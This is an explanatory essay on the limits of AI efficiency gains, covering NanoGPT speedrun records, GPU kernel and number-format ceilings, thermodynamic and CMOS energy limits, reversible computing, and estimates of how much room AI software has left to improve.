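Neither of the usual arguments gives a useful lower bound on the compute needed for learning tasks. The counting argument works only if the algorithm has to tell different answers apart, but many different sets of model weights predict text equally well. The reading argument works only if every part of the input matters, but a model can learn to predict text without seeing most of what people have written. A program that learns about language from text must read some of it, but nobody knows how little would be enough.

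A training run that reaches the target shows that the minimum compute is no higher than the amount it used. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, so the methods of 2019 used at least 700 times the minimum. Their ceiling share was at most 0.14%, and possibly far lower.

A 700-fold fall over seven years averages about 2.5-fold a year, but two data points can't show whether the pace is changing. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides many more data points. Competitors race to train a language model with 124 million active parameters on one machine with eight H100 chips. They stop when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls to 3.28 on a sample of web text. The project's record list, copied on ecosyste.ms, starts with a time of 45 minutes in May 2024.

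*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later records. The record was 214.2 seconds at the start of 2025. In June 2026, a post collected on Backlist reported a new record of 77.34 seconds. The Chinese company Caiyun announced 76 seconds on 8 September, according to TMTPost's *彩云科技：AI团队两次刷新大模型训练速度世界纪录*. By late October the record was 39.9 seconds, and on 28 October Brunborg reported 6.7 seconds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

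| Date | Seconds | Doublings since the row above | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 2,700 | | |
| Start of 2025 | 214.2 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| June 2026 | 77.34 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 September 2026 | 76 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 26 |

The records up to September 2026 suggested a floor of about 75 seconds, but seven weeks later the record was less than a tenth of that. Proportional gains had clearly been shrinking, and so had the individual improvements. The first four records of 2025 cut the time by an average of about 5% each, and the next 25 by just over 1%. The 75-second estimate comes from fitting the formula for a constant share of excess compute to the records from the start of 2025, June 2026 and September 2026.

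The slowdown was real, but it showed at most a limit on the methods competitors were then using, not the minimum compute the task needs. Similarly, silicon's limit applies only to solar cells made of silicon alone. Progress may instead have slowed because fewer people were trying.

Seconds are also an imperfect measure of compute. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by 16 changes from 2025. About 19 seconds came from changes to the model or how it learns, and 9 seconds from engineering that mostly made better use of the machine. Such engineering can cut the time without reducing the number of arithmetic operations, and it has its own limit because the chips can't run beyond full capacity.

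### When the answers are already stored

Brunborg's gain came from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. The method looks up n-grams and gives the model hints about what comes next, so the model doesn't have to learn every common phrase through training. Whether this counts as a more efficient way to train a language model or as a different task depends on the rules.

If the rules let competitors store anything in the program, someone could include the weights of a finished model and load them, with no training required. Someone else could include the test text itself and predict it perfectly. The minimum compute would fall to the amount needed to read a file.

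Storing answers in advance doesn't remove the floor for sorting. A program could store the correct rearrangement for every possible order of 20 items, which would take about 2.4 billion billion entries, but it would still need at least 62 comparisons to identify the right entry. Bosagh Zadeh's floor also holds, since he allows the algorithm unlimited time to analyze the network's layout beforehand and counts only the comparisons it makes once the costs are in place. Both floors come from the information the algorithm must get about an input that wasn't available in advance. In the speedrun, every competitor has the text beforehand, so in principle there is nothing left to find out.

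Stricter rules can also leave much less room for improvement. A separate speedrun track for optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 attempts by AI agents on this track with the human record. Its percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, an efficiency gain of only 27%. The best agent needed 2,726 steps. On the main track, where competitors can change much more, the time fell 400-fold.

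Even without stored weights, a program contains some of the answer. Competitors choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by doing many earlier runs, which the record time leaves out. Similarly, when a laboratory trains a small model on text that a larger one wrote, the small model may need very little training compute, but only because the laboratory already used a great deal on the larger one. An analyst who counts only the final run will record a large gain in efficiency, which may disappear when the larger model's compute is included.

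## Parts of the AI software stack with ceilings of their own

Several layers of software affect how much chip time training a model takes. The learning algorithm and the training data determine how much arithmetic the model needs to reach a given capability. The number format determines how many bits each arithmetic step uses. Kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip, determine how close the chip comes to its top speed. Nobody knows the ceiling for learning algorithms or data, but the ceiling for number formats and kernels is easy to calculate.

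The simplest case, from Cunningham and colleagues, is a kernel that runs at 50% of the chip's peak speed. Its ceiling share is 0.5, so it can become at most twice as fast, however much research goes into it. The peak is the number of operations the chip's circuits can perform each second, and software can't change the circuits.

### How busy the chips are

Some kernels are already closer than that. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each word to the others in a text. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention kernel for Nvidia's B200 chip that reaches 1,613 trillion operations a second. That is 71% of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers, which leaves room for a 1.4-fold improvement. Six months later, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reported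 1,787 trillion, or 79% of the peak.

Even the remaining 1.26-fold gain may be out of reach. In one test of the newer kernel, the chip's matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all the idle cycles would increase speed by only 3.7%. The test ran at a lower power setting than the speed record, but the gap probably exists because the official peak assumes a clock speed the chip can't sustain under heavy load.

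The newer kernel also loses some accuracy because it replaces the exponentials in attention with an approximation that is off by up to 7%. Later steps cancel much of this error, but on the longest texts one set of training gradients was still about six times less accurate than with the older kernel. The newer kernel was about 12% faster on average than the older one when each word was compared with all the others. Most language models compare each word only with earlier ones. In that case the gain was about 3%, and the first half of the computation was 1.5% slower.

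Whole training runs use chips much less fully than a good kernel does. Developers measure this with model FLOP utilisation, the arithmetic the model needs divided by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* puts xAI's utilisation at about 11%, citing a person who saw an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company said most of xAI's competitors find it hard to pass 40%.

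Much of the loss comes from waiting. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, half of the model's attempts at its training tasks finished within about 12 minutes, but in one training step out of five, at least one attempt took more than six hours. The chips that update the model would have been idle for most of that time if they had waited for every attempt, so the team let them continue with whatever results had arrived.

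Small installations have less of this trouble. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives about 50% utilisation for its mid-sized models on four chips. If large runs can't exceed 50% either, a developer at 40% can improve by only 25%, not the 2.5-fold that the theoretical peak allows. Utilisation isn't a goal in itself, though, since the report's smallest model used the chips poorly but processed 15 times as much text per second as its largest.

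### How many bits each number needs

Developers long trained language models with 16-bit numbers, and many now use 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Shorter numbers take less memory, and chips can multiply them faster. The B200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, so speed has risen in proportion to the reduction in bits. If this holds down to one bit, the least that can carry any information, going from 16 bits to one would make multiplication 16 times as fast. That is four doublings, and 4-bit training has already used two of them.

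The last two doublings would also need new hardware. A chip whose fastest arithmetic is 4-bit does no more operations per second on 2-bit numbers than on 4-bit numbers, so most of the gain would come from new chips and wouldn't count as software progress.

Training may fail at precisions well above one bit. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that was trained mostly in 4-bit arithmetic on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and predicted text almost as well as an 8-bit version. For *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The models' final prediction errors were within about 1.2% and 0.8% of the 16-bit results, but only because the last 15% of the layers stayed in 16 bits. When the researchers put every layer of one of these models, with 8 billion parameters,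 into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

The table gives the largest improvement that each ceiling allows, assuming that 100% utilisation and one-bit training are possible.

| Part | Present level | Most it can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Attention kernel, FlashAttention-4 | 71% of peak | 1.4× |
| Attention kernel, Stashuk and colleagues | 79% of peak | 1.3× |
| Whole training run, xAI | 11% of peak | 9× |
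| Whole training run, hard for most rivals to exceed | 40% of peak | 2.5× |
| Number format | 16 bits | 16× |
| Number format | 8 bits | 8× |
| Number format | 4 bits | 4× |

Gains from utilisation and number format multiply, so a developer who trains in 8 bits at 40% utilisation could become at most 20 times as efficient through these two parts of the stack. If these parts alone had to supply a threefold gain every year, they would reach their combined limit in under three years.

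Analysts who multiply the gain from lower precision by the gain in utilisation can count the same improvement twice. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures the utilisation of a 4-bit run against the chip's 16-bit peak. Switching to 4 bits therefore raises measured utilisation even if the chips are no busier, and the figure can exceed 100%.

### Learning algorithms and data

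No comparable calculation exists for learning algorithms. Epoch AI notes that the modern Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold when the comparison is extended to 10^23 operations, about the scale of the largest runs in that data. A kernel could improve that much only if it had started at 0.005% of the chip's peak. The figure is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations or fewer, but even a gain a hundred times smaller would exceed any still available from kernels or number formats.

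Data quality may matter even more. The same essay argues that much of recent software progress probably came from better data, such as carefully filtered text and text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. These past gains don't show how much more progress better data could bring.

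When gains from different parts of the stack multiply, one part reaching its ceiling slows overall progress but doesn't stop it. Suppose better kernels raise efficiency 1.2-fold a year and better algorithms and data raise it 2.5-fold, for a total of threefold. Once the kernels reach their ceiling, efficiency still grows 2.5-fold a year.

### When costs add

Costs that add up behave very differently. Suppose a task needs two processes, and neither can replace the other. They now use c_1 and c_2 units of compute, and the whole task used c_0 at the reference date. Efficiency is then c_0 / (c_1 + c_2), and turning this upside down gives

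1/A = c_1/c_0 + c_2/c_0

Now write A_1 for c_0/c_1, which is how efficient the whole task would be if the first process were its only cost, and A_2 for c_0/c_2. The equation becomes the one that Cunningham and colleagues use:

1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2

Suppose both processes start at 50 units, so A_1 and A_2 are both 2 and A is 1. AI then makes the second process 100 times more efficient and leaves the first unchanged. A_2 rises to 200, 1/A becomes 0.505, and A becomes 1.98. A hundredfold improvement in half of the task slightly less than doubles overall efficiency, and no further improvement in that half can raise A above A_1, which is still 2.

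| Second process cheaper by | Total compute | A | Second process's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 2× | 75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10× | 55 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100× | 50.5 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1,000× | 50.05 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If the second process improves at a proportional rate g_2, total efficiency grows at g_2 times that process's share of the cost, which works out as

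(1/A) · dA/dt = g_2(1 − A/A_1)

This is the growth rate of the logistic curve, with A_1 as the ceiling. A cost that nobody is reducing therefore slows progress exactly as a floor would, and an analyst who sees only the total can't tell the two apart.

The 16-bit layers in the models that Agrusa and colleagues trained limit the speedup in this way. If every layer takes equal time in 16 bits, and that time falls in proportion to the number of bits, moving 85% of the layers to 4 bits cuts total training time to 0.15 + 0.85/4, or 36% of the original. Training becomes about 2.8 times as fast instead of four times. Moving those layers to one bit would make training 4.9 times as fast, and even if they took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed 6.7 times.

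When two processes run at the same time, the total time is the longer of the two, so speeding up only one can abruptly stop helping. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that for a typical block of attention work on the B200, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles if the chip's dedicated circuits do them. Faster multiplication alone would then save no time. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports a similar result. Using 4-bit arithmetic was expected to speed up attention on the B200, but it did so only when one of the two multiplications stayed in 8 or 16 bits. The exponentials were no faster, and converting their results to 4 bits added work to the slowest stage.

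Nvidia's newer B300 chip does exponentials twice as fast and 4-bit multiplication 1.5 times as fast. But *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) found that attention as a whole didn't become 1.5 times as fast, apparently because smaller steps once hidden by the slower multiplications now took up more of the time.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for a temporary acceleration that ends once AI has improved the parts it is good at. In the earlier example of two equal processes, if AI halves the cost of the second every three months, total efficiency rises by 88% in the first year and 6% in the second. Someone who tracked only the second process would record a 16-fold gain in each year.

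A spurt in efficiency can be much larger if the improving part starts out using most of the resources. If it starts at 90% of the total, efficiency can rise almost tenfold before stalling, and for a while this looks just like progress in the whole system.

AI improving AI doesn't prevent the stall. Late in a spurt, each doubling of A_2 halves the second process's share of the cost, so total growth stays steady only if that process's rate of improvement doubles too. In the example from Chan and colleagues, which describes an intelligence explosion, each doubling raised the growth rate by only 31%. With that increase, total growth would fall by about a third with every doubling of A_2. Even this overstates growth, because AI researchers become cheaper to run only as the total cost falls.

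A study of AI agents shows how uneven the gains can be. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small program for training a language model and told them to reduce the use of one resource at a time while keeping the model about as accurate. Agents could run up to 100 experiments in each search. The best searches by agents using Claude Opus 5 cut training time from 600 seconds to 210, and cut the memory the trained model needs for each active request from 33,790 kibibytes to 1.

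How much the improvement reduces total memory depends on the size of the model and the number of requests a server handles at once. The starting model had about 50 million parameters, which take up roughly 98,000 kibibytes at 16 bits each. The 33,790-fold improvement would cut the combined memory for parameters and requests by only a quarter on a server that handles one request at a time, but 35-fold on a server that handles 100 at once.

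A stall need not last. Once the first process accounts for nearly all the cost, cutting its cost by 1% lowers the total by almost 1%, which gives researchers a strong reason to switch to improving it. Progress could then come in spurts, with the slowest parts setting the average pace.

### What AI can check cheaply

Which parts of the software stack improve first may depend on how easily an AI system can tell whether a change worked. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. They argue this from first principles, without data.

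Testing a training method can take far more time and compute than testing an attention kernel. An agent can test a kernel in seconds by comparing its output with that of a slower, trusted program and timing both. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their 4-bit training methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and some weaker methods looked better at first. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the point where the all-4-bit run failed, takes about 1.4 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That would take one B200 six months at 40% utilisation.

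If the parts that are easy to check are also nearest their ceilings, AI would speed up progress most where the least remains. This is a conjecture, as Cunningham and colleagues discuss low ceilings and easy checking separately and don't claim that they go together. Attention kernels fit the idea, since they are easy to test and already run at 70% to 80% of peak. The memory experiment doesn't, because an agent could check memory use within minutes and still found a 33,790-fold saving. Number formats don't fit either, as they have a low ceiling but are hard to test.

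Short experiments can also lead to better learning algorithms. Chen and colleagues had an agent combine ideas from their ten-minute experiments into a new program, then used that program to train a model for an hour. The model's training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program with the same amount of arithmetic. An hour on one chip is still a very short test compared with the run in which 4-bit training broke down.

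## Thermodynamic limits on computation

Software can bring a chip closer to its peak speed, but only chip designers can raise the peak. Physics limits how much computation they can get from each joule of energy. The most general limit concerns the heat a computer gives off when it loses information.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

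The formula comes from counting states. A memory cell with unknown contents could hold a 0 or a 1, but after a reset to 0 it has only one possible state. Physicists define entropy as k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so the reset lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which requires at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T.

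At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. For example, an AND gate, one of the basic parts of chip logic, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which.

Cooling the computer lowers T, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and an ideal refrigerator uses exactly as much energy doing this as the cooling saves. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that can flip using about five times the minimum energy. It works at −269°C, and its developers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips. An ideal refrigerator would need about 70 joules to remove each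 joule of heat at that temperature, which would cut the advantage to about 14,000-fold, and real refrigerators need more energy than that.

Tolerating errors lowers the minimum, but not by much at useful error rates. In *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty*, Gammaitoni calculates that a reset that fails 20% of the time needs only about a quarter of the usual heat. By the same formula, a reset that fails 1% of the time, which is far too often for ordinary computing, saves only 8%.

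### From erasures to operations

Applying this limit to AI chips requires an estimate of how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimate 10 bits for an 8-bit operation. It takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They put current chips at about 10^13, which leaves room for 6.5 OOMs of improvement.

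The figure of 10 holds only if the intermediate steps lose almost no information, but in ordinary circuits they lose a lot. Demaine and colleagues measure the loss gate by gate. An AND gate has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so it loses one bit. A standard 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates and 56 small adders, so by this measure it loses about 115 bits. That would lower the ceiling to about 2.6 × 10^18 operations per joule and the room for improvement to 5.4 OOMs. Reaching the higher ceiling would require arithmetic circuits that avoid most of their internal erasures.

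The estimate for current chips is easier to check. NVIDIA lists 17.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second for Rubin, its 2026 AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives the chip's power rating as 2.3 kilowatts, which works out to 7.6 × 10^12 operations per joule. The figure is 5.6 × 10^12 for a full rack of 72 chips, which NVIDIA rates at up to 227 kilowatts, and 7 × 10^12 for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of the chips.

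So the estimate of 10^13 was slightly too high even for a chip released a year later, and the distance to the ceiling is 6.6 to 6.7 orders of magnitude rather than 6.5. These figures assume peak rates, and real training runs get fewer operations per joule.

### The limit of present chip technology

Chips will run into other limits long before Landauer's. Nearly all of them use CMOS, a technology that stores bits as electric charge and turns most of the stored energy into heat when a bit changes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that such chips can reach about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

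Switching transistors uses part of the energy. Each switch needs between 10 and 350 times Landauer's minimum, because random thermal motion would flip bits at lower energies. A 4-bit operation also takes many switches. Ho and colleagues start from a bare multiplier of about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time, and allow for up to 3,000 switches to include control circuitry.

The rest of the energy goes mostly to charging the wires between transistors. This energy grows with the wire's length, its capacitance (the charge it holds at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage. Shorter wires will reduce it, but capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to perhaps 0.1, below which transistors no longer switch off cleanly enough. With every quantity in the middle of its estimated range, wires and transistors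 use about the same amount of energy.

The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the possible gain over the H100 could plausibly be as low as 40-fold or as high as 1,000-fold. It also understates the energy used to move data to and from memory, because it mainly covers the short wires inside the arithmetic units. In figures Ho and colleagues collected for modern chips, fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules, some 500 times as much as a 16-bit operation. Programs that fetch new data every few operations will therefore have a lower efficiency limit.

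The table repeats their comparison for Rubin, using their assumption that the energy an ideal chip needs per operation grows with the square of the number of bits.

| Number format | Rubin, operations per joule | CMOS limit | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170× |
| 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150× |
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310× |

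At 16 bits, Rubin does only about 20% more operations per joule than the H100. Nvidia has improved efficiency much more in the shorter formats, but Rubin is still further from its limit at 4 bits than at 8, because halving the number of bits only doubles its speed, while an ideal chip would become four times as fast.

Manufacturers are still improving transistors. In *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, Lee (2026) reports that IBM's new sub-1-nanometre technology, which could reach the market within five years, is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip the company presented in 2021. A 70% gain is about 11% a year and covers about a tenth of the distance to the CMOS limit, measured in orders of magnitude.

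AI hardware as a whole has improved faster, at roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, presumably because of better chip designs and shorter number formats. At that pace, chips would reach the CMOS limit in 15 to 17 years and Davidson and colleagues' calculated ceiling in about 45 years. AI systems that design chips could shorten both periods.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat released by an operation that loses no information. A NOT gate loses none, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always determines its input. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that such reversible gates have no fundamental lower bound on the heat they release. A computer can perform any computation with reversible gates if it keeps enough extra bits to reconstruct every input.

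These extra bits pile up, and Landauer concluded that they would fill the memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts how his colleague Charles Bennett found a way around this in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns the rest of the memory to its blank state without erasing anything. This takes twice as long, and the computer still has to store all the extra bits until the backward run begins.

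A computer with less memory can save a few intermediate states and recompute the others when it needs them. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, analyse the extra computation this requires. With room for three saved states, a calculation of four steps takes nine moves, counting both forward and backward moves. Eight steps with four saved states take 25 moves, and 16 steps with five take 71. Each extra saved state doubles the length of calculation the computer can finish without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of moves.

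Each move also releases some heat unless the computer runs infinitely slowly, so erasing as rarely as possible can use more energy than erasing every old state. Suppose a computer has room for eight saved states, and erasing one takes five times as much energy as a reversible move. Erasing every old state uses 6 units of energy per step, one for the move and five for the erasure. The best schedule runs reversibly for seven steps and then erases one state, which averages 2.6 units per step.

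A computer that runs slowly enough dissipates almost no energy in its reversible operations, but if it has room for only eight saved states, it must still erase at least one state every 64 steps during a long calculation. Limited memory therefore sets a minimum energy per step, which is 1/64 of what the minimum would be if the computer erased every state.

### Hardware that recovers energy

Reversible logic saves little energy on an ordinary chip, which wastes the energy of its charges however carefully a program avoids erasing bits. It needs adiabatic circuits, in which the supply voltage rises and falls gradually and most of the charge flows back to the supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a paper on software for designing such circuits, gives the heat from charging a wire or transistor as

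heat = (RC / t) · CV²

where R is resistance, C is capacitance, V is voltage, and t is the time over which the voltage rises. Doubling t halves the heat. In practice some losses stay constant and leakage through the transistors grows with time, so beyond a certain point slowing down stops helping.

Thornton also explains why avoiding erasure matters long before chips approach Landauer's minimum. An adiabatic circuit can return its charge to the supply only by undoing the computation that put it there. If it has lost the information needed to do so, it has to discard the charge. Erasing the bit then dissipates as much energy as ordinary CMOS switching, about a million times Landauer's minimum.

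These savings require more hardware. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and they need a special power supply that can waste the energy saved. These designs are also slow. Hannah Earley, co-founder of Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip on half the power.

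Whether it is worth buying more chips to save electricity depends on the price of chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, buying a second chip to halve the electricity bill would cost 20 times what it saved. The gap would be smaller if chips sold for what they cost to make, or if electricity became scarce.

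About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. The most prominent recent one is Vaire's Ice River, described in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. That is a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, about what AI hardware already gains each year. Vaire says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same chip.

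Ice River is a long way from an AI processor. In *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers (circuits that move bits along a row), and would aim for competitive performance with its second chip. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still describes the company's early silicon as proof of concept. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) projects that reversible logic will cut power use 10-fold to 1,000-fold, but the design it presents needs very low temperatures.

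Thornton doubts that adiabatic circuits will suit general-purpose processors and expects them to work best for repetitive arithmetic, which is most of what AI chips do.

### Operations per joule and operations per task

All these limits concern how many operations a chip can do with a joule of energy. How much energy a task needs also depends on the algorithm:

energy per task = operations per task / operations per joule

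Thermodynamics limits only the bottom of this fraction. The top has its own lower bounds, which come from mathematics.

Suppose a task takes 10^20 8-bit operations. It would use about 3.7 kilowatt-hours on Rubin and 3.3 joules on a chip at the ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Both chips perform the same number of operations, so efficiency measured in operations doesn't change. If a new algorithm then needs half as many operations, efficiency by this measure doubles and the task uses 1.7 joules, even though the chip can't improve.

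Sorting a million items takes at least 18.49 million comparisons. A program that replaces the original list with the sorted one also erases the original order, which contains 18.49 million bits, so it must release at least 5 × 10^-14 joules of heat. A program that keeps a record of the original order has no minimum heat, but it still needs as many comparisons.

Algorithms can also erase far fewer bits without doing less work. Demaine and colleagues study a method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For 1,000 points, their partly reversible version erases about a thousandth as many bits as the usual one, but its running time and memory use are the same up to constant factors, so counting operations would show no progress.

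Efficiency measured in money depends on physical limits. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity could power at most 1.7 × 10^23 4-bit operations on a CMOS chip, however cheap the chip was. As Ho and colleagues point out, this limit could eventually make training runs above a certain size unaffordable.

A limit on chips can therefore look like a slowdown in software. Once chips stop improving, tasks per joule grow more slowly, even if software improves as fast as before. An analyst who estimates software progress from energy use or prices first has to remove the hardware contribution.

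Number formats make this harder. Analysts who measure compute in chip time will count a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic as software progress, while those who count operations won't.

Davidson and colleagues make separate estimates of the room for progress, about 6 orders of magnitude in chip technology and about 13 in software. A software intelligence explosion would run on a fixed stock of chips, so the distance between those chips and Landauer's minimum doesn't affect how far it could go.

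## How far AI software may be from its limits

Davidson and colleagues' figure of 13 OOMs for software comes from a comparison with the human brain, because nobody has a useful lower bound for learning. Later in 2025, Davidson and Houlden worked out the comparison more fully in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and arrived at 6 to 16 OOMs. Forethought, a research organisation, published both estimates. Even 6 OOMs would put the ceiling share at one in a million, where the logistic formula predicts no visible slowdown. But there are two kinds of limit, and AI software could be close to one while far from the other.

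### Downward and upward limits

The downward limit is the least compute a given capability can need. For sorting a list, it is the minimum number of comparisons required. As another example, Davidson and Houlden note that no software could ever give a basic calculator the abilities of a top human expert. The upward limit is the most capability a given amount of compute can yield, such as the best system a developer could train with 10^28 operations.

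Software may have little room to do a task with less compute but much room to do more with a given amount of compute, or the reverse. For example, a noughts and crosses program that never loses needs hardly any compute, so there is little left to save. We can't infer from this how good a chess program the same people could write with a data centre. Conversely, a perfect noughts and crosses program running on a supercomputer can't play any better, but it could use far less compute.

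Analysts express an upward gain in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. It equals the downward gain only if the new software reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such improvements scale-independent.

Suppose instead that two training methods, A and B, are equally good at 10^20 operations, and that B's advantage grows tenfold with every hundredfold increase in the compute it uses. A developer who uses 10^28 operations with B gets a system that would have taken 10^32 with A, an upward gain of 4 OOMs. But B needs about 2 × 10^25 operations to match what A does with 10^28, so the downward gain is only 2.7 OOMs.

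Past improvements seem to have been mostly of this scale-dependent kind. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an article about experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that most of the innovations they tested have small benefits that don't depend on scale. Together, these innovations give less than a 10-fold gain and account for less than 10% of the total improvement extrapolated to 2025. If future improvements are similar, there is more room upward than downward.

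Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if the largest model so far took 10^25 operations to train, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it can't produce a more capable model with 10^25 operations.

Most records of software progress are downward comparisons, which measure how much less compute or time is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Examples include the 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 and the NanoGPT speedrun. Upward comparisons, which measure how much performance improves at fixed compute, are rarer. Faster kernels and shorter number formats count in both directions because they speed up arithmetic regardless of its purpose. For an upward comparison, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which took about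 the same training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Judging by how scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models, the improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year, or about 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs over the five years between them.

### From an automated researcher to a human lifetime

Davidson and Houlden start from the first AI system that can do all the work of AI research. They define it as one that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume training it takes 10^28 operations, a tenth of what they cite as feasible for the largest developer by 2030.

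For comparison, they assume that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. If the AI system and a human expert do equally useful research with each operation, the system needed 10,000 times as much compute to learn as the human did. So software could improve by at least 4 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a human.

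The assumption about equally useful operations fits their definition of the system. A developer with enough chips to do 10^21 operations a second could train it in about four months, then use the same chips to run the equivalent of a million human researchers. A company with 1,000 researchers that replaced each of them with 30 copies at 30 times human speed would have the equivalent of 900,000 human researchers.

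Davidson and Houlden widen the 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6 because they are unsure how much compute the first automated researcher will take to train and how much the brain uses. The gap also depends on how much software improves beforehand. If better methods let a developer train that first system with 10^26 operations, the gap would shrink from 4 OOMs to 2. In a version of their model that starts from 2025 AI, they add 3 OOMs to the total distance, which makes it 9 to 19 OOMs.

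### Learning better than a brain

The rest of the estimate comes from ways an AI system could learn more efficiently than a person. The table lists Davidson and Houlden's ranges and the basis for each.

| Possible improvement | Gain | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10× to 100,000× | 1 to 5 | Calculation from rough inputs |
| More time on relevant material | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 | Hours in a day, then judgement |
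| Better-quality data | 3× to 300× | 0.5 to 2.5 | Judgement |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× | 0.5 to 2 | Judgement |
| Going beyond the variation between people | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 | Rough calculation |
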